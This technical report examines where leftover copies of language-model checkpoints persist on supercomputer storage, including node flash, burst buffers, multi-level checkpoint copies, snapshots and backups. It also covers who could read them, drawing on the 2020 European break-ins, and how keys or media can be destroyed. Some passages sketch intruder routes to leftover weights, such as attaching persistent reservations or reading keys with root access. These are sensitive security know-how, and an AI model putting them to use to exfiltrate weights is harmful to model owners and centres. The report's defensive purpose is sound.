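OLCF has stricter rules for protected data such as medical records. It reboots the compute nodes before and after each job that uses such data, according to its *Scalable Protected Infrastructure (SPI)*. OLCF's *Arx2 storage system gets a powerful upgrade* (2025) explains that the second reboot is meant to clear leftover data from memory. A reboot doesn't clear flash, but the nodes start from a system image that mounts only Arx, a separate file system for protected data. If the image also leaves out the node drives, protected checkpoints can't be written to them.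 OLCF's guidance doesn't mention the drives.

### El Capitan: flash shared by 16 nodes

A Rabbit node has 16 flash drives and its own processor. Each El Capitan rack has two Rabbit nodes, each connected directly to 16 compute nodes, according to LLNL. If a compute node crashes, the Rabbit node that holds its files is still running.

Every job gets about 200 GB per compute node at `/l/ssd`, and the other nodes in the job can't access those files directly. LLNL removes all the data there when the job's allocation ends, but it doesn't publish how.

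LLNL has also invited some users to test storage that the Rabbits create for a single job. Flux Framework's *Flux with Rabbits*, a guide to El Capitan's job scheduler, lists the stages:

1. Setup creates the file systems on the chosen Rabbits.
2. The Rabbits copy in any files the user asked for.
3. The compute nodes mount the file systems, and the job runs.
4. The compute nodes unmount them.
5. The Rabbits copy out any files the user asked for, typically to Lustre.
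6. Teardown destroys the file systems.

The user has to request step 5 in advance or move the files during the job. Otherwise the data "is lost", according to NearNodeFlash's *Rabbit User Interactions*, the manual for Rabbit's software. After an error, a job may skip straight to teardown. The manual's example is a file system that fails to mount, which happens before training starts. It is unclear whether a crash during training can also make a job skip to teardown.

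Flux records how long each stage took. A user can look up a job's teardown time, and if there is none, the file system may still exist. Another command lists which Rabbits the job used. Both help a team confirm that a checkpoint is gone, and the list would also help someone with administrator access look for it.

"Lost" means that the user can't get the data back, but the data may still be on the flash. Rabbit's software divides each drive into namespaces, sections that behave like separate drives. When a Rabbit is idle, the drives it uses for jobs should have no namespaces. NearNodeFlash's *NVMe Namespaces* explains how administrators find and delete namespaces that match no current allocation, which implies that teardown sometimes leaves them behind.

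Deleting a namespace may not erase it. IBM's *Secure data deletion for NVMe drive*, a general guide for servers with these drives, says that deleted namespaces "are not erased". As a remedy, IBM's *Deleting stray NVMe namespaces of an NVMe drive* describes creating many small namespaces on the drive and then destroying the encryption keys for all of them. It is unknown whether Rabbit's software or LLNL's staff do anything similar.

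This matters most for an option called `raw`, which gives a job storage with no file system on it. On an ordinary file system, a user who reads a new file sees only what was written to it. With raw storage, a job could in principle read whatever the drive returns for blocks that an earlier job used. Drives normally return zeros for the unwritten parts of a new namespace, which should prevent this. LLNL lists only the XFS and Lustre file systems as available for testing, so users there may not have `raw`.

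According to NearNodeFlash's *Storage Profile Overview*, administrators can choose how the Rabbits spread data across drives and which options to use when creating a file system. Those options can affect old data because the standard tool for creating an XFS file system normally discards every block first, which signals to the drive that their contents are no longer needed, but one option turns this off.

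### Storage that outlasts the job

Rabbit's software also has a command, `create_persistent`, for storage that outlasts the job. Later jobs can attach this storage by name, and it remains until a job runs `destroy_persistent`, which fails if another job is using the storage. The manual gives no expiry date, so a forgotten checkpoint could remain there indefinitely.

Any compute node on the machine can mount persistent storage that uses Lustre, and several jobs can use it at once, but only compute nodes wired to the Rabbits that hold the storage can mount it if it uses XFS. A job needs only the storage's name to attach it. The manual doesn't explain whether one user can attach another's storage, though ordinary file permissions would presumably still apply. LLNL also doesn't say whether its users can create persistent storage.

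The idea is older than Rabbit. In slides from Livermore, Faaland (2023) calls these commands "DataWarp directives", after the burst buffer software Cray wrote for machines such as Cori. DataWarp allocated portions of Cori's flash either for one job or as "persistent" space, according to NERSC's *Burst Buffer NUG monthly telecon 26th Jan 2017* (2017).

A reservation on Cori could be as large as 50 TB, enough for 51 full checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter model, and a user could request several reservations at once. NERSC's *Cori Burst Buffer* warned users not to treat reservations as permanent, since unstable hardware could make them unavailable. This didn't erase the data, so a checkpoint might become accessible again if the hardware returned to service.

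Only compute nodes could read the burst buffer, so to read it, an intruder logged in as the owner would have had to submit a job and attach the reservation by name. This takes a few lines of script.

When a job with its own storage ended, DataWarp copied out the requested files, unmounted the file system and destroyed the logical volume beneath it, according to slides from the Cray User Group (2018). A logical volume is a named portion of one or more drives. Destroying it deletes the record of which parts of the drives belonged to it, but by default Linux's volume manager leaves the data in place. It is unknown whether NERSC changed that setting or otherwise erased the drives between jobs or when Cori closed.

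The slides also mention a rare fault in which the software processed a teardown before the matching setup, which could take nodes out of service. Storage created after its teardown had run would presumably have stayed until staff noticed it.

Current machines offer the same choice. MPCDF's *Using Flash-based I/O-Accelerators on Viper-GPU* describes how, on this German supercomputer, one job creates a named buffer, other jobs use it, and a final job deletes it. The documentation for Slurm, the scheduler on many supercomputers, describes persistent storage as a typical use of burst buffers. A team that wants to delete every copy of a model therefore needs to list its persistent buffer reservations as well as its directories.

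### How SCR makes several copies of each checkpoint

A checkpoint on a node's own drives is no help if that node fails. Multi-level checkpointing deals with this by keeping quick copies on the nodes and slower, safer ones on the parallel file system. Scalable Checkpoint/Restart (SCR), a library that began at Livermore and that Zimmer lists among the software for Frontier, works roughly as follows:

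1. Each process writes its part of the checkpoint to storage on its own node, either a drive or a file system held in memory.
2. SCR protects those files against the loss of a node. It can copy them to a partner node. Or it can compute parity data across a group of nodes, which takes less space and allows it to rebuild the files of any one node from the others.
3. SCR keeps a set number of checkpoints on the nodes and deletes older ones.
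4. At longer intervals, it copies a checkpoint to the parallel file system, in the background if the centre has set it up that way.
5. If a node fails, SCR rebuilds the missing files on a spare node and the job restarts from them.
6. If the job has to end before the latest checkpoint reaches the parallel file system, SCR's scripts try to collect the pieces from the surviving nodes and copy them there.

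Deleting the checkpoint from the scratch file system removes only the copy from step 4 or 6. The copies on the nodes last until SCR replaces them or the centre cleans the nodes.

Step 5 can leave an unplanned copy. SCR can't delete files on a node that has stopped responding, so the failed node keeps its piece of the checkpoint while the job continues on the spare. Staff may then take the node away for repair with the piece still on its drives. A piece stored on flash survives the loss of power that clears the node's memory.

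Copies in memory can also outlast a job if the node keeps running. Chien (2025), in *Junk files left under /dev/shm that jam the node*, reported that a chemistry program created about 4,000 files in a node's shared memory. After a crash, the files stayed there and could leave too little memory for later jobs. They held the program's working data, but a checkpoint stored there would also remain until someone deleted it or rebooted the node.

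NVIDIA's Resiliency Extension, an open-source library for keeping long training jobs running through failures, uses the same method on GPU clusters. Each process saves its part of the checkpoint to its own node, and the library can replicate the parts to other nodes. After a failure, the processes load the most recent checkpoint for which they can find every part. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM training software labels these saves "non-persistent", but the files stay on the drive until something removes them.

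Newer research systems add more storage levels. TierCheck (2026), for example, keeps copies of checkpoints in a neighbouring node's memory. As local saves get faster, teams can save more often, and more of a run's checkpoints will exist only on the nodes, so fewer will reach tape or a snapshot.

### What one leftover node holds

Suppose a job trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 nodes and spreads its 980 GB training state evenly. Each node saves about 15.3 GB, of which 2.2 GB is 16-bit weights. If each node also stores a copy of a partner node's data, the total doubles to 30.6 GB per node. Using parity across groups of eight nodes instead adds a seventh, for a total of 17.5 GB per node.

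Protection against failures also reduces the number of nodes an intruder needs. If each node holds its own piece and its neighbour's, every second node is enough. With parity, any seven nodes in each group of eight will do:

| What the software saves | Data per node | Fewest nodes that give the complete weights |
|---|---|---|
| An even share, with no second copy | 15.3 GB | 64 |
| An even share, with parity in groups of eight | 17.5 GB | 56 |
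| An even share, with a partner copy | 30.6 GB | 32 |
| All the 16-bit weights, and an even share of the rest | 153 GB | 1 |
| The 16-bit weights alone, for inference | 140 GB | 1 |

In the first three rows, one leftover node has between 1.6% and 3.1% of the checkpoint, which is too little to run the model. A single drive on Frontier would hold half of its node's share, or 7.7 GB without a partner copy.

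El Capitan's design stores the checkpoint on fewer devices. If the 64 nodes fill four groups of 16, each of the four Rabbits holds a quarter of the checkpoint, or 245 GB. If a fault left the data on all four, the entire model could remain.

The fourth row can arise when the GPUs in each node hold the whole model between them and the nodes divide only the optimizer's state. If every process saves everything in its own memory, each node writes all 140 GB of weights plus 1/64 of the other 840 GB. Training software can avoid duplicating the weights by having only one node save each piece, but a system designed for quick recovery may keep the extra copies.

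Complete models more commonly end up on every node through inference, which means running a finished model. Loading a 140 GB model from the parallel file system to 64 nodes at once is slow, so users copy the weights to the node drives first. OLCF recommends distributing large input files with `sbcast`, which puts a whole copy of a file on each node in the job. With 64 nodes, one command would create 64 copies of the model, or about 9 TB in total. If the copying fails partway, `sbcast` may leave partial files on the nodes.

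A Frontier node could store about 25 copies of the 140 GB of weights, and one copy would fit even in the 200 GB that El Capitan provides at `/l/ssd`. A cleanup that missed just one of the 64 nodes would still leave a complete copy of the model.

While the job runs, an intruder who has taken over the owner's account could probably start a program on the same nodes and read the files. After the job ends, the owner and the intruder normally both lose access to those nodes. If the cleanup failed to delete the files, the next user on the node might be able to read any that all users have permission to read. If the cleanup worked, recovering the files would require administrator access or physical access to the drives.

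### Why deleted data stays on flash

A flash drive can't overwrite data in place. It writes in small units called pages but can erase only large blocks of many pages. When a program overwrites part of a file, the drive writes the new data to an empty page, updates its internal map to point there, and marks the old page as stale, leaving its contents intact.

The drive later reclaims the space by picking a block with many stale pages, copying the pages still in use to another block, and erasing the entire first block. This is much like repacking a tape in HPSS, except that it happens automatically and actually erases the old block.

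Deleting a file doesn't start this process by itself, because the file system changes only its own records. The operating system must also send the drive a discard command, also called a trim, to mark the pages as free. Linux can send one at every deletion, in periodic batches, or never. Without this command, the drive treats the deleted checkpoint as live data and may copy it to a new block while reclaiming space.

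After a discard, a drive commonly returns zeros for the deleted areas, so even an administrator can't recover the data with ordinary reads. The old flash pages may still hold the data until the drive erases their blocks. Reading those pages would take special equipment or the manufacturer's own tools, and the pieces would be out of order. An intruder with a stolen password couldn't do this, but a well-funded laboratory that had the drives might be able to.

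There is no fixed limit on how long deleted data stays on a drive. A drive in constant use reclaims blocks quickly, while an idle one may leave old blocks in place. Suppose the 64-node job saves every 24 minutes, the interval used for Apertus. At 15.3 GB per save, a Frontier node would take nearly four days to write as much data as its drives can hold, or just under two days with partner copies. Until then, the drives have little need to erase old blocks. If the job ends after a few hours and the next one doesn't request the drives, pieces of the checkpoint could remain much longer.

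Overwriting a checkpoint with zeros is also less reliable on flash than on a hard disk, because the drive writes the zeros to new pages instead of over the old data. NVMe drives have commands that erase everything, either by clearing the flash or by replacing the drive's encryption key, according to NVM Express' *How do you securely erase data on an NVMe SSD?*. These commands generally require administrator access, so a user who wants a node's flash erased after a job has to ask the centre.

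## Who can read a leftover copy: the 2020 supercomputer break-ins

A stolen login may be enough to read a deleted checkpoint that is still in a snapshot, while reading old data from a flash drive's stale pages requires the drive itself and special equipment. In May 2020, intruders used stolen logins to get into supercomputers across Europe, and in at least some cases they also gained administrator rights.

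### The closures of May 2020

EPCC at the University of Edinburgh, which ran ARCHER, then the UK's national supercomputer, was one of the first centres to react. Cray, the machine's manufacturer, had found traces of an attack that another site had warned it about. The incident lasted from 11 to 21 May, according to *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020). Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation’s Supercomputers*, writes that the warning had passed from the Jülich research centre in Germany to Cray's German staff, then to its British staff, and then to Edinburgh. Davenport led the response at the University of Bath, whose cluster, Balena, went offline two days after ARCHER's trouble began.

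On 14 May the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich blocked outside access to all its high-performance machines, according to a notice reproduced in LMU's *NOTE* (2020). CSCS, the Swiss centre where the Apertus team later trained its models, shut down the same day. bwHPC's *IT security incident* lists five more systems that went offline in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, two of them at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* cites a journalist's count of at least nine affected supercomputers in Germany.

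Recovery took between nine days and about a month:

| System or centre | Incident or closure began | Users returned |
|---|---|---|
| ARCHER, Edinburgh | 11 May | 22 May |
| Balena, Bath | 13 May | 22 May |
| CSCS, Switzerland | 14 May | By 27 May |
| LRZ, Germany | 14 May | After 1 June |
| KIT, Germany | Mid-May | Mid-June, with restrictions until August |

The ARCHER date comes from a university statement quoted by Paul (2020), and the Swiss and Karlsruhe dates from CSCS (2020) and KIT (2020).

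Not every closure followed a break-in. Isambard, a regional machine in the west of England, went offline although there was no evidence that intruders had gained access, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020). Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre blocked logins as a precaution.

Closing a system to users also stops them from deleting their files. LRZ's machines kept running jobs while nobody could reach them from outside, so a training run there could have kept writing checkpoints that its owner could not delete.

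Recovering from a break-in can also create copies of deleted files. EPCC reset ARCHER's local file systems, probably the machine's own system disks, to their state before the compromise and scanned the mounted file systems for compromised files. If a centre reset a file system that held checkpoints, any that users had deleted since the earlier state would reappear. Police and prosecutors were investigating at LRZ, and if investigators copy disks as evidence, those copies may also contain deleted files.

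### How the intruders used accounts

In LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), its director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, said the intruders had apparently hijacked user accounts, which let them jump from local computers to a supercomputer and then from centre to centre. Researchers often have accounts at several centres and log in with SSH keys, which are pairs of files that can replace a password. Davenport points out that a centre can't tell whether a user has protected the private half with a passphrase, or even which machine it is stored on.

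Engström (2020) told Swedish users in *Security precautions due to recent HPC intrusions abroad* that the intruders had gained elevated privileges at the affected sites and used them to capture more logins. Davenport reproduces a message in which another British site reported that its intruder had obtained root, the administrator account. Computing relays a journalist's claim that intruders also obtained root at one or more German sites. Most of the centres don't mention privileges in their own statements. EPCC changed its administrator credentials, but it would probably have done that as a precaution even if the intruders hadn't gained elevated privileges.

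Bath reopened without knowing which flaw had given the intruders root access, so it couldn't be sure the flaw was fixed. In June 2026 Davenport wrote that people without access to classified information still didn't know which flaw it was.

It is also uncertain how long the intruders had access. Bath treated 3 to 15 May as the period of exposure, although Balena went offline on 13 May. Kranzlmüller mentioned in passing that the first hacks had been observed at the beginning of the year, about four months before the closures.

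### What they took

Nobody has established what the intruders wanted. EGI (2020), the federation behind much of Europe's shared research computing, said some affected facilities had cryptocurrency-mining malware. Edinburgh denied that its incident was related to mining, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). Davenport suspected that the mining was camouflage.

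Edinburgh found no evidence that the incident had affected research data. Bath was more cautious, saying it had "no evidence (either way)" about whether the intruders had taken anything. The two statements are compatible, because an intruder with root access can often alter the logs that would show a theft.

Kranzlmüller doubted that research data was the target. He argued that outsiders would find the data hard to use and that researchers publish their results anyway. He also expected LRZ's monitoring to catch any large transfer.

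These arguments are reasonable for a climate simulation but apply poorly to a language model. Widely available software can run most models' weights, and a company that sells access to a model may never publish its weights. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB, which is a small transfer at a centre where users routinely move terabytes.

### Intrusions since 2020

Help Net Security's *Linux malware backdoors supercomputers* describes Kobalos, malware that the security company ESET found on research clusters. Kobalos was separate from the 2020 break-ins and was in use before them.

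The largest claimed theft is from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, China, which serves more than 6,000 clients. In February 2026 an anonymous account offered samples of what it said were more than 10 PB of stolen data. Yee reports in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers* that CNN could not verify the claim, but that several experts who looked at the samples thought they were genuine. The seller said extracting the data had taken about six months.

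If that is true, the transfers averaged about 55 TB a day, or 640 MB per second, and nobody stopped them. At that speed, copying the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take less than four minutes. The total copied would be larger than all the checkpoints the Apertus runs wrote, which are estimated at about 7 PB.

Intruders breached South Africa's Lengau supercomputer in late May 2026. The responsible minister blamed vulnerabilities in an ageing system, parts of which vendors no longer fully supported (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Cause of breach on SA’s supercomputer revealed*).

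The most recent case closely resembles the 2020 break-ins. Between 10 and 13 November 2026, intruders attacked Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that was once the world's fastest. Haslam (2026) reported in *Japan’s most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked* that they had installed unauthorized software and might have taken the personal data of more than 4,000 users. They also stole hundreds of private keys that open accounts on other supercomputers and cloud services, according to ServerNews' *Из систем суперкомпьютера Fugaku украдены сотни закрытых ключей* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Hackers infiltrate Japan's former world-leading Fugaku supercomputer* that a week after the attack, RIKEN, which operates Fugaku, still didn't know what had left its network.

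There seems to be no publicly known case of anyone stealing model weights from a snapshot or a tape archive. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because Bath and RIKEN could establish little about what they had lost. Reading a file from a snapshot may also leave less trace than reading the live file, because a snapshot is read-only and the file's access time there presumably doesn't change.

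### Oak Ridge's three kinds of directory

File permissions determine what an intruder can read with one stolen account. Each of OLCF's three work areas on Orion has a three-digit permission code covering the usual classes of reader. The first digit applies to the directory's owner, the second to its group (normally the project's members), and the third to everyone else on the system. A 7 lets people list, enter and change the directory, a 5 lets them list and enter it, and a 0 keeps them out.

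| Area | Code | Project members | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member Work | 700 | No access, except for the member whose area it is | No access |
| Project Work | 770 | Can read and change | No access |
| World Work | 775 | Can read and change | Can read |

The codes apply to the top directory of each area, and files inside have their own permissions. If a checkpoint in Member Work is marked readable by everyone and its owner moves it to World Work with `mv`, the file normally keeps that marking, and any user of the system can read it.

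Permission to change a directory includes permission to delete from it, so a project member can normally delete a colleague's checkpoint from the top level of Project Work. Someone from another project can copy a checkpoint from World Work but can't delete it.

OLCF removes some of these choices for sensitive work. Projects under export control have no World Work area and no space on the Kronos archive. For projects with the strictest protection, such as those with medical data, OLCF sets home directory permissions to 700 and automatically resets them if a user changes them. That would limit the exposure from a careless change, though OLCF doesn't specify how soon the reset happens.

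At the other extreme, users can ask for a website directory for sharing files publicly. Its 5 GB limit is too small for most language models, but the 16-bit weights of a model with 2.5 billion parameters would just fit.

OLCF also forbids sensitive information in file names, job names and other unencrypted text. This rule is sensible for checkpoints because their names can remain in purge lists and archive indexes after the files are deleted.

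### Who can read which copy

A stolen account lets an intruder read whatever its owner could. Root access on a login node exposes much more, because root can normally act as any user who has files there. Both kinds of access go through the file system, which shows only files that still have a name somewhere. An intruder needs control of the storage servers or the physical medium to read data that has no name.

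The table applies this to the leftover copies described so far. It assumes that nobody has encrypted the data.

| Leftover copy | Owner's account | Another user's account | Administrator of the storage | Someone with only the medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint on scratch | Yes | If permissions allow | Yes | Fragments |
| Snapshot | Yes, where users can reach it | If the old permissions allow | Yes | Fragments |
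| Lustre's planned trash can | Yes | No, by default | Yes | Fragments |
| Tape copy of a file deleted from disk | At most by asking staff | No | Yes, until the software removes it | Often whole files |
| File deleted from HPSS | No | No | Possibly, with an old catalogue | Whole files or large parts |
| Compute node's drives after a job | No | Only if cleanup failed | Possibly | Pieces, or sometimes a whole model |
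| Freed blocks on scratch | No | No | Scattered fragments | Scattered fragments |

The first three rows matter most for a break-in like those of 2020, because in those cases an intruder needs no knowledge of the storage hardware. The last two columns matter more for an insider, or for anyone who handles tapes and drives after a centre retires them.

Leftover copies also let an intruder steal files that were deleted before the break-in. If snapshots keep deleted files for *R* days, the intruder can reach checkpoints that users deleted up to *R* days before the break-in, as well as everything that was live during it.

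If a cluster was exposed from 3 May 2020, as Balena was, and kept seven-day snapshots like NERSC's, an intruder could have read a checkpoint deleted as early as 26 April. If it kept monthly snapshots for 17 weeks, as Idaho National Laboratory does, the deletion could have been as early as 5 January. These examples are hypothetical, since Bath hasn't described any snapshots on Balena.

After a break-in, a centre can disable stolen logins by resetting every password, but it can't stop an intruder from using a model they have already copied. EPCC had all its users set a new password and upload a new key, which stopped the stolen logins from working. Self-service requests rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May.

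### Commercial weights at Los Alamos

Bath had a policy of putting no sensitive data on its cluster. Most models trained on public supercomputers have been open, such as BLOOM and Apertus, so thieves had little to gain by stealing them. That is changing as companies bring unpublished models to government machines.

In January 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement with the US national laboratories to run one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share the machine, and Los Alamos planned to move it to a classified network. The announcement didn't specify where the weights would be stored, whether snapshots or backups would cover them, or what would happen to an old model when a newer one replaced it.

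Running a large model there could put complete sets of weights on many nodes, as it can on Frontier, and each time the weights were replaced, the old version would have to be removed.

In a 2024 report on securing model weights, the US research organization RAND advised AI developers to keep all copies of their weights on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access, and to reduce the number of people who can reach them. A team that follows this advice could still miss copies that the storage system made automatically. With daily snapshots and tape copies, one file can become a dozen within two weeks.

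### Are old copies easier to steal than live ones?

There is a good case that leftover copies are not a separate security problem. While a model is in use, an intruder who can read yesterday's snapshot can usually read today's file too, and today's model is probably better. On an isolated network, the same barrier protects old and new copies. Encrypting the drives protects snapshots and freed blocks along with everything else, and one strict list of authorized users can control access to them all.

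Centres have also made the 2020 method harder to use. By August of that year, KIT required a one-time code as well as a key for interactive logins, a check that protects live and deleted checkpoints equally. At the British meeting in late May, someone asked whether such a second check would be overkill. According to the notes, it seemed a reasonable way to stop attacks from spreading between systems, and US centres already used it widely. Users of Frontier, a US supercomputer, log in with a second factor.

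For a machine like Venado, on a classified network with few users, this argument is fairly convincing. The main exceptions are insiders and discarded hardware. Drive encryption doesn't stop an insider with a valid login, because the system decrypts files for anyone who has permission to read them. It does protect a discarded drive or tape, as long as the key isn't stored with it.

On a shared research system, a leftover copy can be easier to steal than the live one, because the two don't always have the same protection. A team may move its final model to a more secure machine and delete the original, so the snapshot is the only copy an intruder on the first machine can reach. Or the team may restrict a checkpoint that was open to everyone, while the snapshot keeps the old permissions.

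## Destroying the key, the data or the medium

Better logins and permissions keep intruders away from a leftover copy but don't remove it. A centre that can't wait months for a snapshot to expire or a tape to be reused can destroy the key that decrypts the data, overwrite the data, or destroy the drive or tape. Destroying the key is by far the quickest and also covers freed blocks scattered over hundreds of drives, but it works only on copies encrypted with that key.

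### File keys and master keys in Storage Scale

Storage Scale can encrypt each file with its own key. The software encrypts ("wraps") that file key with a master key, then stores it in the file's inode (Gerrard, Bolinches and colleagues, *IBM Storage Scale*, 2024). The master key is on a separate key server. To read a checkpoint, a node identifies itself to the key server with a certificate, obtains the master key, unwraps the file key and decrypts the data.

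A snapshot contains the same encrypted blocks and the same wrapped key as the live file. If nobody can obtain the master key, the live checkpoint, its snapshot copies and any blocks left on the drives all become unreadable at once. This is cryptographic erasure, which IBM's *Encryption* calls secure deletion. File names, sizes and dates stay readable because Storage Scale encrypts only the contents.

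The software can wrap one file key up to eight times, with different combinations of master keys. If any one combination is enough to open the file, an administrator has to destroy at least one key in every combination to prevent the file from being opened.

### IBM's steps for secure deletion

A master key usually protects some files that have to survive. Suppose a project has 20 checkpoints of 980 GB under one master key and wants to get rid of 15. The procedure in IBM's *Secure deletion* would work like this:

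1. The team deletes the 15 checkpoints with ordinary `rm`.
2. An administrator creates a new master key and changes the encryption policy so that new files use it.
3. The administrator runs a policy that scans all the files, unwraps every file key that depends on the old master key, and wraps it again with the new one.
4. The administrator removes the old master key from the key server. The deleted checkpoints' file keys still depend on it, so they are now useless.
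5. On every node that has ever read or written a file under the old key, the administrator runs a command that clears the key from memory.

Rewrapping changes only a small key for each file, so the software doesn't have to rewrite the 4.9 TB in the five surviving checkpoints. If the team deletes a checkpoint after step 3, removing the old master key has no effect on that checkpoint, because its file key already depends on the new one.

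Nobody can change a file in a snapshot, so the copies there presumably still depend on the old key after rewrapping. Destroying that key would then make the snapshot copies of the five surviving checkpoints unreadable too, along with those of any other file that used the key.

According to IBM's *Encryption and snapshots*, written for an older version, an administrator must delete all the affected snapshots before the key disappears, because neither snapshots nor live files can be removed without it. If a centre destroyed the key first, an unreadable 980 GB checkpoint would take up disk space until the centre restored the key from a backup, which would also make the checkpoint readable again.

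In IBM's order, the snapshots are already gone when the centre destroys the key, so destroying it mainly makes the freed blocks unreadable. After a serious leak, a centre might reasonably destroy the key first and accept the wasted space.

### Copies that survive the key

Storage Scale decrypts a file for any program that is allowed to read it, so `cp`, `dd` and `tar` produce unencrypted copies, whereas a block-level copy of a whole storage volume stays encrypted (Kaplan, 2016, *IBM Spectrum Scale transparent cloud tiering*). If a user copied a checkpoint to HPSS or a node's drives, destroying the master key doesn't make that copy unreadable.

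Backups have the same problem and are easier to overlook because they run automatically. According to IBM's *Encryption and backup/restore*, Storage Scale sends all data to backup software unencrypted. The backup software may encrypt it again, but with a different key. IBM's own backup client encrypts data only if an administrator turns the option on, according to IBM's *Data encryption during backup or archive operations*.

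Tape systems can also have several keys for the same data. IBM's *TS7700 Encryption Support V2.0*, which covers a storage system for mainframes, describes encrypting a tape's data key separately for a main site and a disaster-recovery site, so that each can read the tape with its own private key. If a centre set up its tapes this way and destroyed only the main site's key, the disaster-recovery site could still read the checkpoint.

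The master key may also have copies. Gerrard and colleagues strongly advise centres to back up their master keys, since losing one means losing the data. A backup of IBM's key server includes its database and keystore, according to IBM's *Configuring backup and restore*, so restoring an old backup could bring back a deleted key. Oracle warns that this can happen with its key manager. IBM says its product allows up to 20 running copies of the server, and the deletion has to reach every one.

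An encrypted copy becomes unreadable at

t = min(D, max(K₁, K₂, …))

where D is the date the encrypted data disappears and K₁, K₂ and so on are the dates when each copy of the key disappears. Suppose a centre backs up its key server at 01:00 every day, keeps each backup for 30 days, and removes a master key at noon on 2 March 2027. The last backup with the key expires on 1 April. Without encryption, nobody could give a date for when the checkpoint's freed blocks would become unreadable. With it, the date is 1 April at the latest, if no other copy of the key exists.

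A centre may be able to make old backups unusable sooner if it protects them with a key in a hardware security module, a device that stores keys. Refreshing that key does this to all older backups, according to IBM's *Restoring a backup file*. The centre would need to make a new backup immediately afterwards.

Keys also stay in the memory of the nodes that use them. In *Encryption key lifetime and cache questions*, Wahl (2025), an engineer at the Ohio Supercomputer Center, wrote that he had never found a documented limit on how long they stay there. He confirmed that the purge command works without shutting down Storage Scale. It clears keys only from the node where it runs, so an administrator has to repeat it across the cluster. Purging doesn't help if an intruder with root access has already copied the key from memory.

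Decrypted contents can reach a node's drive as well. Storage Scale can use local flash as a read cache, but by default it doesn't cache decrypted data there. An administrator can allow this, for example because the flash drive encrypts its own contents. IBM's *Encryption and a local read-only cache (LROC) device* warns that secure deletion is no longer guaranteed with such a drive, because Storage Scale doesn't control the drive's key.

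Sharing one master key between many projects makes secure deletion much harder. To erase one team's checkpoints, the administrator first has to rewrap every other team's files. Files in other file systems that use the same key need rewrapping too, and IBM warns of irreparable data loss if the administrator forgets them.

It would be simpler to give each important training run its own fileset and master key. When the run ended, the team could copy the few checkpoints it wanted to keep into a fileset with a different key, delete the rest and their snapshots, and have the run's key destroyed. Other projects would not need to do anything.

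Encrypting whole drives is less selective. On IBM storage servers with self-encrypting drives, turning the encryption off replaces every drive's key and erases all the data on the system. This is useful when a centre retires the hardware, but it can't remove just one project's checkpoint.

### Can Lustre's keys do the same?

*Lustre Client Encryption* (Buisson, 2022) reports that Lustre can encrypt file contents and, since version 2.15, file names. Version 2.15 was the most common version in the 2026 survey, so many centres already have the software. The compute nodes encrypt the data before sending it, and only they need the master keys, as Simmons notes in a documentation patch. The storage targets and their snapshots therefore hold only encrypted contents.

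Lustre uses fscrypt, a part of Linux that protects each directory tree with a master key. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)*, fscrypt normally calculates each file's key from the master key and a random 16-byte number stored with the file. Nobody can calculate the file keys without the master key, so destroying the master key works in principle as it does on Storage Scale.

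Storage Scale and fscrypt differ mainly in how a team keeps the files it still wants. Storage Scale can rewrap those files' keys, but fscrypt can't change a directory's master key, so the team would have to copy the files to a new directory with a different key. For five full checkpoints, that means writing 4.9 TB again.

It also matters where the centre keeps the master key. On the University of Tübingen's cluster, users can encrypt Lustre directories and unlock them with passwords. The encrypted master key is in a "policy" file in a `.fscrypt` directory on the same Lustre file system. Removing the policy ends access to everything encrypted with it. But this is an ordinary file deletion, which can leave remnants of the file behind. Tübingen also backs up the policy files regularly and advises users to keep their own backups.

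Someone who recovered the files in `.fscrypt` and knew a valid password could therefore unlock the checkpoint again. Changing the password beforehand may not help, because the old password presumably still unlocks older backups of those files. To erase data reliably with Lustre's encryption, a centre would need to keep the master keys elsewhere, such as on a dedicated key server, and control every backup of them.

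Lustre's HSM and backup tools can also produce unencrypted copies. *Lustre Client Encryption* (Buisson, 2023) described how HSM could archive an encrypted file with its key, and listed archiving without the key as future work, partly to avoid making unencrypted copies.

Encryption can still help in a break-in like those of 2020. An intruder with root access can read any data whose key is in use. But an old checkpoint in a locked directory would have been safe if nobody unlocked it during the attack and the intruder couldn't find the password. Tübingen's sample job script reads the password from a file to unlock the directory, and an intruder with root access could read that file too.

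Encryption slows saves. Buisson's optimized version reduced write speed by 5–10% for large files, while Tübingen warns of losses of up to 30% for some workloads. That may be acceptable for a run's final checkpoints, but less so for saves made every few minutes.

### Why overwriting misses the old blocks

Overwriting a file before deleting it destroys the old data only if the new data is written to the same place. This is normally the case on an ordinary hard disk with ldiskfs and no snapshots. ZFS, which Orion's targets use, never overwrites live data in place. When a user writes zeros over a checkpoint, ZFS puts them in free blocks, points the file to those blocks and marks the old ones as free. The old blocks still hold the weights, even if the centre has never taken a snapshot.

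Flash drives also write the zeros to a different place from the old data, whatever the file system. Tübingen's instructions for encrypting an existing directory include overwriting the original files once, with a warning that they may still be recoverable, especially from flash. The university recommends encrypting data from the start.

An administrator could try to overwrite the old blocks by filling all the free space. If half of Orion's 679 PB of hard disk were free, this would take more than 20 hours at the system's theoretical top speed of 4.6 TB per second. Other users would have no room to save their work, and the drives could still hold old data in areas that the file system can't address.

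### Clear, purge and destroy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard American guidance on erasing storage media, SP 800-88. The current version, Revision 2, came out in September 2025. In the public draft from July of that year, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, define three categories:

| Category | What it should prevent | Can the medium be used again? | Examples |
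|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Simple recovery through the normal interface | Yes | Overwriting every address that a user can reach |
| Purge | Recovery with the best laboratory techniques | Potentially | A drive's built-in sanitize command; cryptographic erasure |
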